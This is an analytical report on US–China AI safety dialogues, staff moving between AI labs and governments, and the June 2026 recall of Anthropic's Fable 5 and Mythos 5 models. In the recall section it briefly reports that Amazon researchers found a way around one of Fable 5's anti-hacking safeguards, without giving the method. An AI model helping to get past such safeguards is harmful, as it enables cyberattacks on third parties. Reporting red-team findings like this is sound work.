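The official talks in Geneva in May 2024 went badly. The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. The Americans wanted to discuss the most extreme risks of AI in some detail, but the Chinese wanted relief from American export controls on advanced AI chips. The conversation turned to politics and trade. Ryan Hass, a former official and another member of the Brookings group, called the meeting "shambolic" and blamed poor diplomatic preparation.

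Each delegation's approach was reasonable from its own point of view. American AI policy affects China mainly through the chip controls, so a Chinese diplomat would naturally raise them at a meeting about AI. According to a Chinese account in China-US Focus, official talks on AI tend to stall over American restrictions and sanctions before the two sides discuss the technology.

It was also unclear whom each side should send. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American agencies and offices with something to contribute, none of which is clearly responsible for model testing, release decisions or diplomacy with China on AI risk. China has a similar problem with a different structure. A government in this position can easily send only people who understand the models, or only people with the authority to make promises. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend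 that each side send both.

The official talks in Geneva are hard to reconcile with the idea that unofficial talks prepare the way for official ones. The Brookings–Tsinghua group had met nine times by then, and Hass and Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, had published their advice on an official dialogue the month before. Either government could have asked its own participants what the other side would want to discuss. Perhaps nobody asked, or perhaps officials knew the answer and sent the same people anyway because domestic politics determines who joins a delegation.

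### The government dialogue since May 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to start a new official dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in mid-May 2026. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminal hackers.

At Davos in January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for a revival of official AI talks, and in Munich in February, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks. But MacCarthy and Schonander date the turning point to 7 April, five weeks before the summit, when Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown flaws in software and that it would not release the model to the public. Participants in the unofficial talks had long discussed the danger from non-state actors, but after the Mythos announcement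 the two presidents had little need of their advice to recognise it.

There is a better case that unofficial talks influenced Chinese politics over several years. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces China's interest in AI safety to a small group of its scientists in the late 2010s. It argues that safety became a legitimate policy subject in China, though a less important one than economic growth, because senior Chinese figures attended international events such as the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Without that change, Xi might have had no advisers who wanted the dialogue. However, Bletchley was a public summit convened by a government, so this is evidence for the influence of international contact in general more than of private meetings.

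Progress after May was slow. Bessent had said talks might begin within four to eight weeks, but no official talks on AI had taken place by mid-September, according to *لماذا تختلف أمريكا والصين حول مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي؟*, a Financial Times article by Olcott, Leahy and colleagues, published in Arabic. Meanwhile, Chinese think tanks and technology companies had been holding informal talks with their American counterparts. Participants on both sides were worried about losing control of very powerful systems, but said the rivalry between their countries made it much harder to agree on guardrails.

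*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on 24 September, during Xi's visit to Washington, that the two governments had just held their first AI dialogue, apparently not counting the Geneva talks. The governments then announced that they would hold the next exchange in November and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. In a September speech, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

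As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Staffing matters because existing lines have failed when needed. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the US defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis hotline, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. The unofficial dialogues have been more durable than many official ones. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended several military, police and climate dialogues, but the Brookings–Tsinghua group kept meeting.

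Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. This would go well beyond the nuclear statement, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appears in no written statement from the talks. The Chinese state news agency reported Xi as saying only that the countries should work together to keep AI under human control, and did not mention the military, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). By early December, there seems to have been no public report that the promised November session had taken place.

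After nearly seven months, the dialogue's confirmed results were an exchange of views, an agreement to set up a warning channel, and a date for another meeting. That is more than the Geneva talks immediately produced, and it is too early to call the dialogue a failure.

### Lab staff and Chinese experts

Staff of American labs have also met Chinese experts without their governments. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere sent people to two confidential meetings in Geneva in July and October 2023, according to DailyAI, citing the Financial Times. Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not take part. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and state-backed institutions, and the big Chinese AI companies ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu were reportedly absent. The labs therefore met people who might influence Chinese rules, but not the competitors those rules would govern.

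In October 2026 a delegation from Concordia AI visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed technical staff and other employees on China's approach to AI safety, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026), a local news site's summary of a Politico report. The account of the discussions comes from two of Concordia's leaders, Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng, who said they covered Chinese research, safety concerns and whether countries could coordinate to slow the development of very powerful systems. Ng said American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would slow down if the United States did.

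Concordia cannot answer that question on China's behalf, because it controls neither the government nor a lab. It can tell OpenAI's researchers how seriously Chinese engineers take the danger, which would be hard to learn from published papers. As in the earlier example about assurances, the researchers should give its account weight only if Concordia would also tell them when Chinese companies did not care.

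Chinese companies have become warier of American visitors. In July 2026 several refused to meet a delegation of advisers to the US Congress, according to *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026). The delegation arrived just as the US was accusing the Chinese company Moonshot AI of improperly using Anthropic's models. Anthropic in turn refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos.

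Public statements can also damage the goodwill built in private talks. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading American labs to slow down, and argued that any slowdown should come with measures to preserve the American lead, including tighter limits on chips for China. His position may be reasonable, but Xiao, whose department had been taking part in the informal talks, told Olcott and colleagues that it had worried and disappointed Chinese safety experts, who had wanted to work with the United States and now saw less room to do so than they had thought.

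### Leaks, and topics that avoid them

The most concrete objection to these meetings is that American researchers may teach a rival how to build better AI, because safety techniques often improve performance too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and training then favours the kind they prefer. This makes the model less likely to do something its developer does not want, but also much more useful, including to an army. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), one of several works to raise the problem, calls such side benefits "capability externalities".

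The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, has proposed a way to choose safer topics. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) ask whether discussing a topic would spread knowledge of how to build systems with greater offensive or dual-use (both civilian and military) abilities. They also ask whether it would reveal, against a government's wishes, how advanced its country's systems are. A participant might reveal this deliberately to build trust, or accidentally while explaining her company's work.

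If a Chinese researcher asks an OpenAI engineer how her company decides whether a model is safe to release, the engineer can explain who runs the tests, who sees the results and who can stop a launch. She would fail the second question if she added that an unreleased model had just passed a difficult hacking test, and the first if she explained which training method made it so good at hacking.

Topics that pass include:

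- lessons from outside audits, risk assessments and other good practice at labs;
- each country's experience of regulating AI;
- red lines, and the international institutions that might be needed;
- rules on what researchers should publish;
- how an AI catastrophe might come about;
- a few technical subjects with little effect on performance, such as detecting when a system is behaving abnormally.

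The method rules out some of the techniques that would improve safety most, because developers find them useful. Guest and Williams do not try to settle how much safety is worth giving up to prevent leaks. They also leave out espionage, which a careful agenda does not prevent, such as the theft of data from a laptop that a researcher takes to Shanghai.

Leaks at meetings may matter less than leaks elsewhere. In September 2026, American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and others of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a rival's model. Chinese officials reject such accusations. Distillation requires access to the rival's product but no contacts on its staff, so keeping lab staff away from safety dialogues would not prevent it.

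Talks can cover a safe topic without making progress on it. The Oxford Martin School's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* looked for common ground by comparing more than 40 policy and company documents from the two countries, leaving out the most sensitive subjects. Kimmel asked 13 people to rate 12 topics on their value and on how likely official talks were to make progress on them. Seven were former US officials who had dealt with China, and six worked on AI safety or took part in unofficial dialogues.

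Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance: nuclear risk and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly everything. Kimmel found the respondents through personal contacts and referrals, so the numbers are weak evidence. Still, a gap like this would be likely if people who attend unofficial talks rarely see what happens to their ideas in official ones.

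The topics that did best overall across both groups included AI's role in chemical, biological and nuclear threats. These topics do rather badly on the two leakage questions, because officials cannot get far in discussing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen without revealing something about what their models can do. They may decide that the discussion is worth revealing this, but they should decide before the meeting.

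### Lobbying, intelligence and the official line

Critics in Washington also suspect that China uses talks to look responsible, delay binding rules and press for chips while conceding very little. Kimmel, who reports these arguments, accepts that China has been slow to enforce earlier promises on cybersecurity and trade, but replies that the countries still share some dangers and can discuss chips in their existing economic talks. Experts on both sides favour keeping chips separate from AI safety talks. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's security centre thinks separate meetings on chips might improve the atmosphere, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that export controls are among China's main grievances, so the separation may be hard to maintain.

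Companies that take part in these exchanges also have products to sell. In May 2026 a group of American and British AI specialists toured DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba Cloud and other Chinese firms. Some of the firms' technicians were eager to trade technical knowledge, according to Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, by a member of the group. A Chinese newspaper later quoted an unnamed person who had met the group. This person thought the visitors knew less than their hosts but called the trip a good way to promote Chinese models abroad.

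Chinese experts have similar suspicions about the United States. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote in May 2026 that China would not accept a passive role in risk assessments defined by the United States alone. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that if Americans use safety talks to press Chinese companies to stop giving their models away, China will see this as an attempt to hold back a competitor.

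Both sides undoubtedly use the meetings to gather information. China Focus recommends that American policymakers treat unofficial research contacts as a source of intelligence instead of a concession, since they are a main way to learn how Chinese thinking is changing. This is a fair reply to the objection that the contacts are a concession, as long as participants know what they must not disclose. But it does little to help a Chinese scientist who has to explain at home why Americans describe her as a source of intelligence.

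Guest and colleagues add that Chinese participants' ties to their government may limit what they can say and affect how others interpret it. Soviet scientists at Pugwash had the same difficulty. An American may be unable to tell whether a Chinese colleague is expressing a personal opinion of a proposal or the government's, and should be cautious about treating the colleague's agreement as independent support. But someone close to officials is more likely to know the government's opinion, which is useful for judging what Beijing might accept.

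Americans who attend face a different pressure, as Guest and colleagues warn that critics at home may accuse them of improper dealings with an adversary and that they could lose credibility or their careers as a result. They suggest inviting people from other countries, so that the meetings look less like a private arrangement between two rivals. They also suggest telling governments who attends but keeping some names from the public, which would protect the participants but make it harder for the public to judge whose interests they represented.

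## How do people and information move between AI labs and governments?

Unlike participants in the US–China talks, lab staff and officials within one country can take jobs on the other side. People who move know how their old workplace makes decisions and can usually still reach their former colleagues. Information also travels without anyone changing jobs, because companies employ people to deal with governments and sometimes report discoveries directly to officials. Most of the prominent American moves of 2026 brought former officials into the labs, while the best-known move in the other direction ended after four days.

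### Britain

Britain brought people from the technology industry into government early. In 2023 Rishi Sunak made Matt Clifford, a technology investor, one of his two representatives for the Bletchley summit, which gave him reason to deal directly with lab chiefs. UK AISI recruited senior staff from the labs, including Jade Leung and Geoffrey Irving.

Logan Graham moved from government to an AI lab. He was a special adviser on AI, science and technology to Boris Johnson when Johnson was prime minister (Willison, *They screwed us*, 2026), and he now leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in the company's models. British special advisers lose their posts when their minister leaves, so most of the political staff Graham knew in Downing Street have probably gone. Lab employees who used to be civil servants or government testers are likely to have contacts that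 last longer.

Yonadav Shavit, of OpenAI's national security policy team, has led the company's work with both institutes, according to *Yonadav Shavit (Yo)*, his profile on the website of MATS, a research training programme. He also helped write the updated Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, which meant he could bring the testers' concerns directly into company policy. Talking to the testers was his assigned job, so the contact was not in itself an informal tie.

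OpenAI advertised for a *National Security Cyber Evaluation Lead* to "own the political, policy, and institutional relationships" around government cyber testing. Technical leaders would often design, run and interpret the tests. An official with a question about a test might therefore reach the person in charge of the relationship before anyone who knows what the model did, and knowing an engineer directly would save time.

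### From the White House to the labs

Three former White House officials took prominent positions at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026.

| Date | Person | Earlier government job | New position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 February (announced) | Chris Liddell | Deputy chief of staff in Trump's first term | Member of Anthropic's board |
| 6 July (start date) | Dean Ball | Senior AI adviser in Trump's second term | Head of OpenAI's Strategic Futures team |
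| 4 August (announced) | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Special assistant to President Obama | Anthropic's chief global affairs officer |

Dean Ball, a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, went to OpenAI months after leaving the White House. He said he would work on frontier policy and internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). He reports to Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, according to The Next Web (2026).

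Within two weeks of starting, Ball was publicly quarreling with people he might have been expected to win over. He had predicted on X that the administration would eventually discourage the use of Chinese models by creating regulatory risk around them. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar and by then an outside adviser, asked whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture, since such a policy would benefit OpenAI. A senior Pentagon official also attacked Ball, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026). Ball replied that he was not recommending the policy.

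Ball had long published his opinions on AI policy, but once he worked for OpenAI, officials had reason to treat his forecasts as lobbying and discount them, as they would the assurances of a contact who would vouch for something regardless of the facts. A former official may therefore know the government well and still have trouble persuading it.

Anthropic's hiring of several former Biden staff aggravated Trump officials who worked on AI, according to Varnham O'Regan's *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach*. The company later came close to hiring a Republican for its top government relations job, but promoted Sarah Heck instead.

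Former Biden officials at Anthropic include Tarun Chhabra, who led the American delegation in Geneva in 2024, and Elizabeth Kelly, according to The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump*. Kelly was the first director of the US AI Safety Institute and ran it when Anthropic signed its testing agreement in August 2024. Researchers who study the revolving door, the movement of staff between regulators and firms, examine whether moves like hers affect how officials treat a future employer. The timing alone is weak evidence that this happened in Kelly's case, because OpenAI signed a similar agreement at the same time and the institute had no power to punish either company.

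Anthropic has since recruited people with better connections to Republicans. Liddell worked for Trump, and before that for Microsoft and General Motors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* (2026). Cuéllar is a progressive, but for several years he has convened bipartisan lunches with Oren Cass, the founder of a conservative think tank. When Anthropic hired Cuéllar, Cass told Reuters that his friend would be "open-minded" towards the administration's positions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. This informal tie helped introduce Cuéllar to officials who might otherwise have seen him only as an Obama appointee.

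It is hard to show that any of these hires changed a decision. In April 2026 relations between Anthropic and the White House briefly improved, and The Daily Beast's *Donald Trump's MAGA Stooge Slithers Into Controversial New Job* suggested that hiring Harrison Fields, a former Trump aide, may have helped. But Anthropic was also sharing details of its Mythos model with officials, who had good reason to want them regardless of whom the company hired. Two months later the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's best models, so hiring Fields and Liddell had clearly not protected the company much.

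The Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) counts more than 100 former senior Biden officials in the AI industry, including 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and 9 at Meta. The group wants to keep such people out of senior posts in a future Democratic administration. Its count does not cover Trump officials or compare AI with other industries, so it cannot show whether AI companies hire unusually many officials. The group also acknowledges that some non-political officials may have left because the new administration pushed them out.

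Many of the people on the list know about defence, chips or procurement. Katrina Mulligan, for example, was a senior Defense Department official and now heads OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government. Contacts like hers are probably more useful for winning contracts than for arranging safety tests. The companies also spend money on federal lobbying. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent $2.22 million and Anthropic $3.53 million, not counting outside firms, so a favourable decision may not be the result of personal connections.

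Ties to a particular official can quickly lose their value when that official leaves. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, helped broker the testing agreements of May 2026. He left at the end of June, though he planned to keep advising from outside, according to The Next Web's *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*.

By then, influence over AI policy had spread to at least five people, including the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that the two disagreed about how far the Treasury should be involved, and that Cairncross's head of policy, Thomas Lind, planned to leave. A lab that had managed with one good contact in the spring now needed several, and had to know which of them disagreed with each other. Axios added that Lind's exit would further deplete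 the administration's technical expertise. That would leave the remaining officials more dependent on what lab staff told them.

### Collin Burns's four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to direct its testing centre, then called CAISI. He started on Monday 20 April, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to anonymous sources in a Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Two people said officials were concerned that he had worked at Anthropic. One added that some senior White House figures had not known about his selection in advance.

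A Commerce Department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve but said that the department had decided to move in a different direction, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. By the department's account, it picked someone else while Burns was still being onboarded. It gave no reason for the change, so its account does not contradict the anonymous one on the main point.

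The department presumably wanted Burns for his experience, because the centre tests unreleased models and few people outside the labs have worked on one. But Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security". Mitchell notes that the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model at the time, so not every part of the government wanted to avoid the company.

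The quarrel with Anthropic explains the decision better than an ordinary worry about conflicts of interest or a general objection to hiring from industry. A director who owned shares in Anthropic would gain if its models did well in tests, but Ball wrote on social media that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock to take the job. The administration had also been comfortable with industry ties in other cases, since both Sacks and Krishnan came to the White House from technology investing.

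In Britain, by contrast, Ian Hogarth stayed on as chair of UK AISI after selling his stake in Anthropic. Burns had also given up a financial interest in the company, but Hogarth's government was on good terms with it. Lab researchers considering a post in Washington may conclude from Burns's case that selling their shares and moving across the country is not enough if the government is on bad terms with their lab.

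### Who runs the American testing centre

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned on 20 July after three months, and a Commerce Department official said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but had not done so by 8 November.

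A company that wanted a personal relationship with the centre's director would have had to start over twice between April and July. Its engineers may have kept their contacts among the testers, although some testers also left. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called for Congress to make the centre a permanent part of NIST, according to MeriTalk. A law could keep the centre from being closed, but it would not stop directors from leaving.

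The centre was losing influence too. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities, without including the centre, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. The centre had published technical assessments of Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, but stopped publishing its evaluations. In August members of Congress began asking why. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported these questions in November without giving an answer. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

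In October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House made decisions on AI, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A senior Commerce official said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had himself invited Cairncross and Kratsios six months earlier to help manage the centre.

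A month later, the Associated Press, relying on two anonymous former officials, described the arrangement as informal. Some critics fear that political appointees will alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that the centre, whose budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, could gain prominence and perhaps money from being closer to the president.

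The evidence so far somewhat favours the critics' reading. By early November the centre had neither a permanent director nor published results, and the report mentioned no new money. But the centre had stopped publishing by August, before the reported move, so the move cannot have caused that unless Cairncross and Kratsios were already in charge behind the scenes, as the October report suggests they may have been.

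The centre's officials could still gain from the arrangement if the White House gives the centre more staff and lets it publish unfavourable findings about an American company. An informal reporting line makes it harder to judge whether they have gained, because outsiders may not learn who asked for a change to a test report. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that officials should explain such decisions in public.

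The new reporting line also gave at least one lab a closer connection to the testers. Ball used to work in the office that Kratsios directs, and the centre tests his new employer's models. There is no evidence that Ball has discussed a test with anyone there. But the company now has a former colleague of the testers' supervisors on its staff, which it did not have in June, and it could turn to him if it were unhappy with a result.

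### Reports about weaknesses in cryptography

While testing unreleased models, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies disclosed this on 5 December 2026 in a joint statement published by OpenAI. They wrote that they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government and had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The government had made its own announcement three days earlier.

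It is important for a government to get this information before the public does, because officials could then urge faster adoption of newer encryption standards, which these weaknesses do not affect, before attackers knew there was anything to look for. The companies also restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. They kept the exact dates of discovery private, so outsiders cannot tell how much time passed before what the companies called "prompt" disclosure.

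The companies did not say whom they had told or how. An engineer may have phoned a friend at an agency, but staff assigned to deal with the government may just as easily have sent a formal report, perhaps under the companies' existing testing agreements. The case shows that labs and the government can keep a serious secret together while they work out a response, but it is not evidence that personal ties made this possible.

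Officials and the labs consulted closely but did not agree on everything. The National Security Agency asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report cited in AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, and they appear to have continued. If the report is right, officials could get the information and influence its release, but could not get the labs to stop the work.

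AFP also notes that the two companies, whose chief executives are rivals, rarely issue joint statements. A shared problem gave them a reason to coordinate, and like the American and Russian weapons laboratories, they could do so without revealing their methods to each other.

### A map of co-authors

Nobody has a list of informal contacts between lab staff and officials, so researchers have to look for public traces of them. *What holds AI safety together?*, a paper by social science PhD students, uses co-authorship. It covers 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions, and links any two people who wrote a paper together.

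The students gave each link a weight of 1/√(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of authors on the paper. The link between two co-authors has a weight of 1 if they wrote the paper alone, 0.5 if it has five authors, and 0.25 if it has 17. This is sensible because people on a long author list may hardly know each other.

More than 95% of the authors belonged to a single connected network, although academics and company researchers formed separate clusters within it. To find the people who linked the clusters, the students measured how often each author lay on the shortest path between two others. Fewer than 10% of authors listed more than one affiliation across the papers, but they made up over 60% of those above the 75th percentile on this measure. Both figures can be right only if that top group contains no more than about a sixth of all authors, instead of the usual quarter. This would happen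 if most authors scored zero, which is likely because an author who appears on only one paper doesn't link any coauthors who aren't already linked.

Most of these authors with multiple affiliations had changed jobs mid-career, often between universities and industry. This fits Granovetter's account that people who change jobs create bridges between workplaces. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced more papers than any other institution, but ranked well below the elite universities in how well connected they were. Their researchers seem to write mostly with each other.

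The students chose the works in their collection by hand, picking ones that practitioners treat as important, and readers objected that this had shaped the result. One pointed out that MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers and that a fuller collection might contain 400 to 500. Universities may also look more central than they are, because such programmes match fellows with mentors from elsewhere and fellows may list a university as their affiliation. The students accepted that this could be a problem and asked for corrections.

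The map is even less informative about ties to government, because the students gave no separate result for government institutes and officials who make policy seldom write technical papers. It can also include co-authors who no longer speak and omit close friends who never wrote a paper together. At best, it shows where an official who knows a few researchers might get an introduction to others, but not whether anyone used the introduction to discuss a safety test.

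### The complaint about funders and fellows

Critics see some of these connections as a network that rich donors built to influence policy. They mainly criticize Open Philanthropy, a foundation that changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of its money. The foundation has close links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and often prioritizes catastrophic risks.

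*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a 2023 Politico investigation, reported that Open Philanthropy effectively created the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The foundation also gave more than $15 million to the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, within two months. Dustin Moskovitz, the foundation's main funder, was an early investor in Anthropic, and one of its senior staff sat on Anthropic's board. The foundation's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president and had once been roommates with her brother, Dario Amodei.

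Critics worried that the fellows would draw Congress's attention to distant catastrophes and away from present harms such as bias and loss of privacy. Some also feared that the network would promote licences for advanced AI that only the largest companies could afford. Jeff Alstott of RAND sent out a licensing proposal in April 2023 and wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. He asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. A RAND spokesperson said this was because the document was not final.

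The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) applied a similar argument to Biden's White House. Jason Matheny founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. While at the White House, he brought in Ben Buchanan from the centre under a law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities and non-profits. Buchanan helped design limits on chip exports to China, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep them. Senator Ted Cruz claimed in 2024 that large AI companies were using such arrangements to influence policy from inside.

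The people and organisations named mostly accepted that the connections existed but denied that anyone had used them improperly:

- Buchanan said that he had followed all ethics rules, answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and worked throughout his career to keep the United States ahead of China in AI.
- Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said that the foundation took no active part in selecting or placing fellows, and that strict rules would burden the biggest companies most.
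- Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the fellowship promoted no particular policy and did not screen applicants for their views on long-term risks.
- RAND and the Georgetown centre both said that donors did not control their findings.
- Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy, and in 2025 he transferred his stake to his charity.

Some of the evidence fits these replies better than it fits the charge. The federal government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's salary every month, so Open Philanthropy was not paying for his work at the White House. OpenAI's Sam Altman supported licensing, but Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark opposed it in June 2023 because it looked like "picking winners". If the network was meant to obtain licences for Anthropic's benefit, one of the company's founders was working against it. Buchanan could also have wanted to limit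 China's access to chips for security reasons, whether or not a company agreed with him.

A milder version of the complaint is more convincing. Donors can affect policy without giving instructions, by deciding which experts can afford to work in Washington. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said the fellowship would consider applicants "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also valued ideological diversity. Congressional offices short of technical staff would then hear more often from people with these interests than from specialists in, say, algorithmic discrimination. Zwetsloot said government offices should have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower them, and hoped programmes like his would one day be unnecessary.

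## What did the June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's models show about relying on personal contact?

In June 2026 the head of Amazon told the US treasury secretary by phone about a weakness in a new Anthropic AI model, and the government forced the model off the market the next day. Agreeing on its return took another 18 days. Personal contact delivered the warning quickly, but it did not help officials judge how serious the problem was, and they did not trust Anthropic enough to accept its opinion.

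### From release to recall

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards to stop people from using it for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected companies use Anthropic's strongest models to find and fix flaws in their own software.

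Researchers at Amazon found a way around one of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June, during a call scheduled about something else. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and added that the hacking abilities of other companies' models worried him too.

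The call may have been less accidental than this suggests. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Nolan (2026) repeats that claim in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, but says it is unclear whether Amazon ran its tests at the government's request.

On Friday the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, but the company did not comply. President Trump personally authorised export controls, and at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. US rules treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export even inside the country, so the ban covered some of Anthropic's own employees. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for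 everyone by about 10 p.m. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, phoned Lutnick about this, Lutnick replied that it was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. He relied on a power in a 2018 law that, according to an export control expert, the department had never used. Other specialists doubted that it applied to software people use remotely, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The order also undid agreements with parties outside the dispute. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest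 U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

Anthropic sent three senior technical people to Washington over the weekend: Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher; Dave Orr, the head of safeguards; and Logan Graham, who had once advised Boris Johnson. They met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday. The talks had stalled by Tuesday, but technical work resumed. On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

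### Two accounts of the same Friday

Officials and people close to Anthropic disagree about much of what led to the order. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* and Axios' *They screwed us* all quote both sides, mostly anonymously.

| Point in dispute | Administration officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
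|---|---|---|
| The release on 9 June | Anthropic failed to "honor" the June executive order and knew that someone might get past the safeguards | The government tested Fable 5 and approved its release |
| First contact on Friday | Officials spent hours early that day asking the company to withdraw the model | The government called at 1 p.m. with a deadline and no details |
| Reaching Amodei | The company said he was at a wellness retreat | He was at no retreat, and executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes |
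| Anthropic's response | The company brushed off the problem and at first would do nothing | The company never refused to fix anything |

Some of these statements could be true together. One person close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times and that nobody objected, while another told Reuters that the government had approved the release. One office may have approved it while others said nothing. Government testers had examined the safeguards before the launch, but they may not have been speaking for the White House. A written approval would settle whether the government approved the release, if either side published one.

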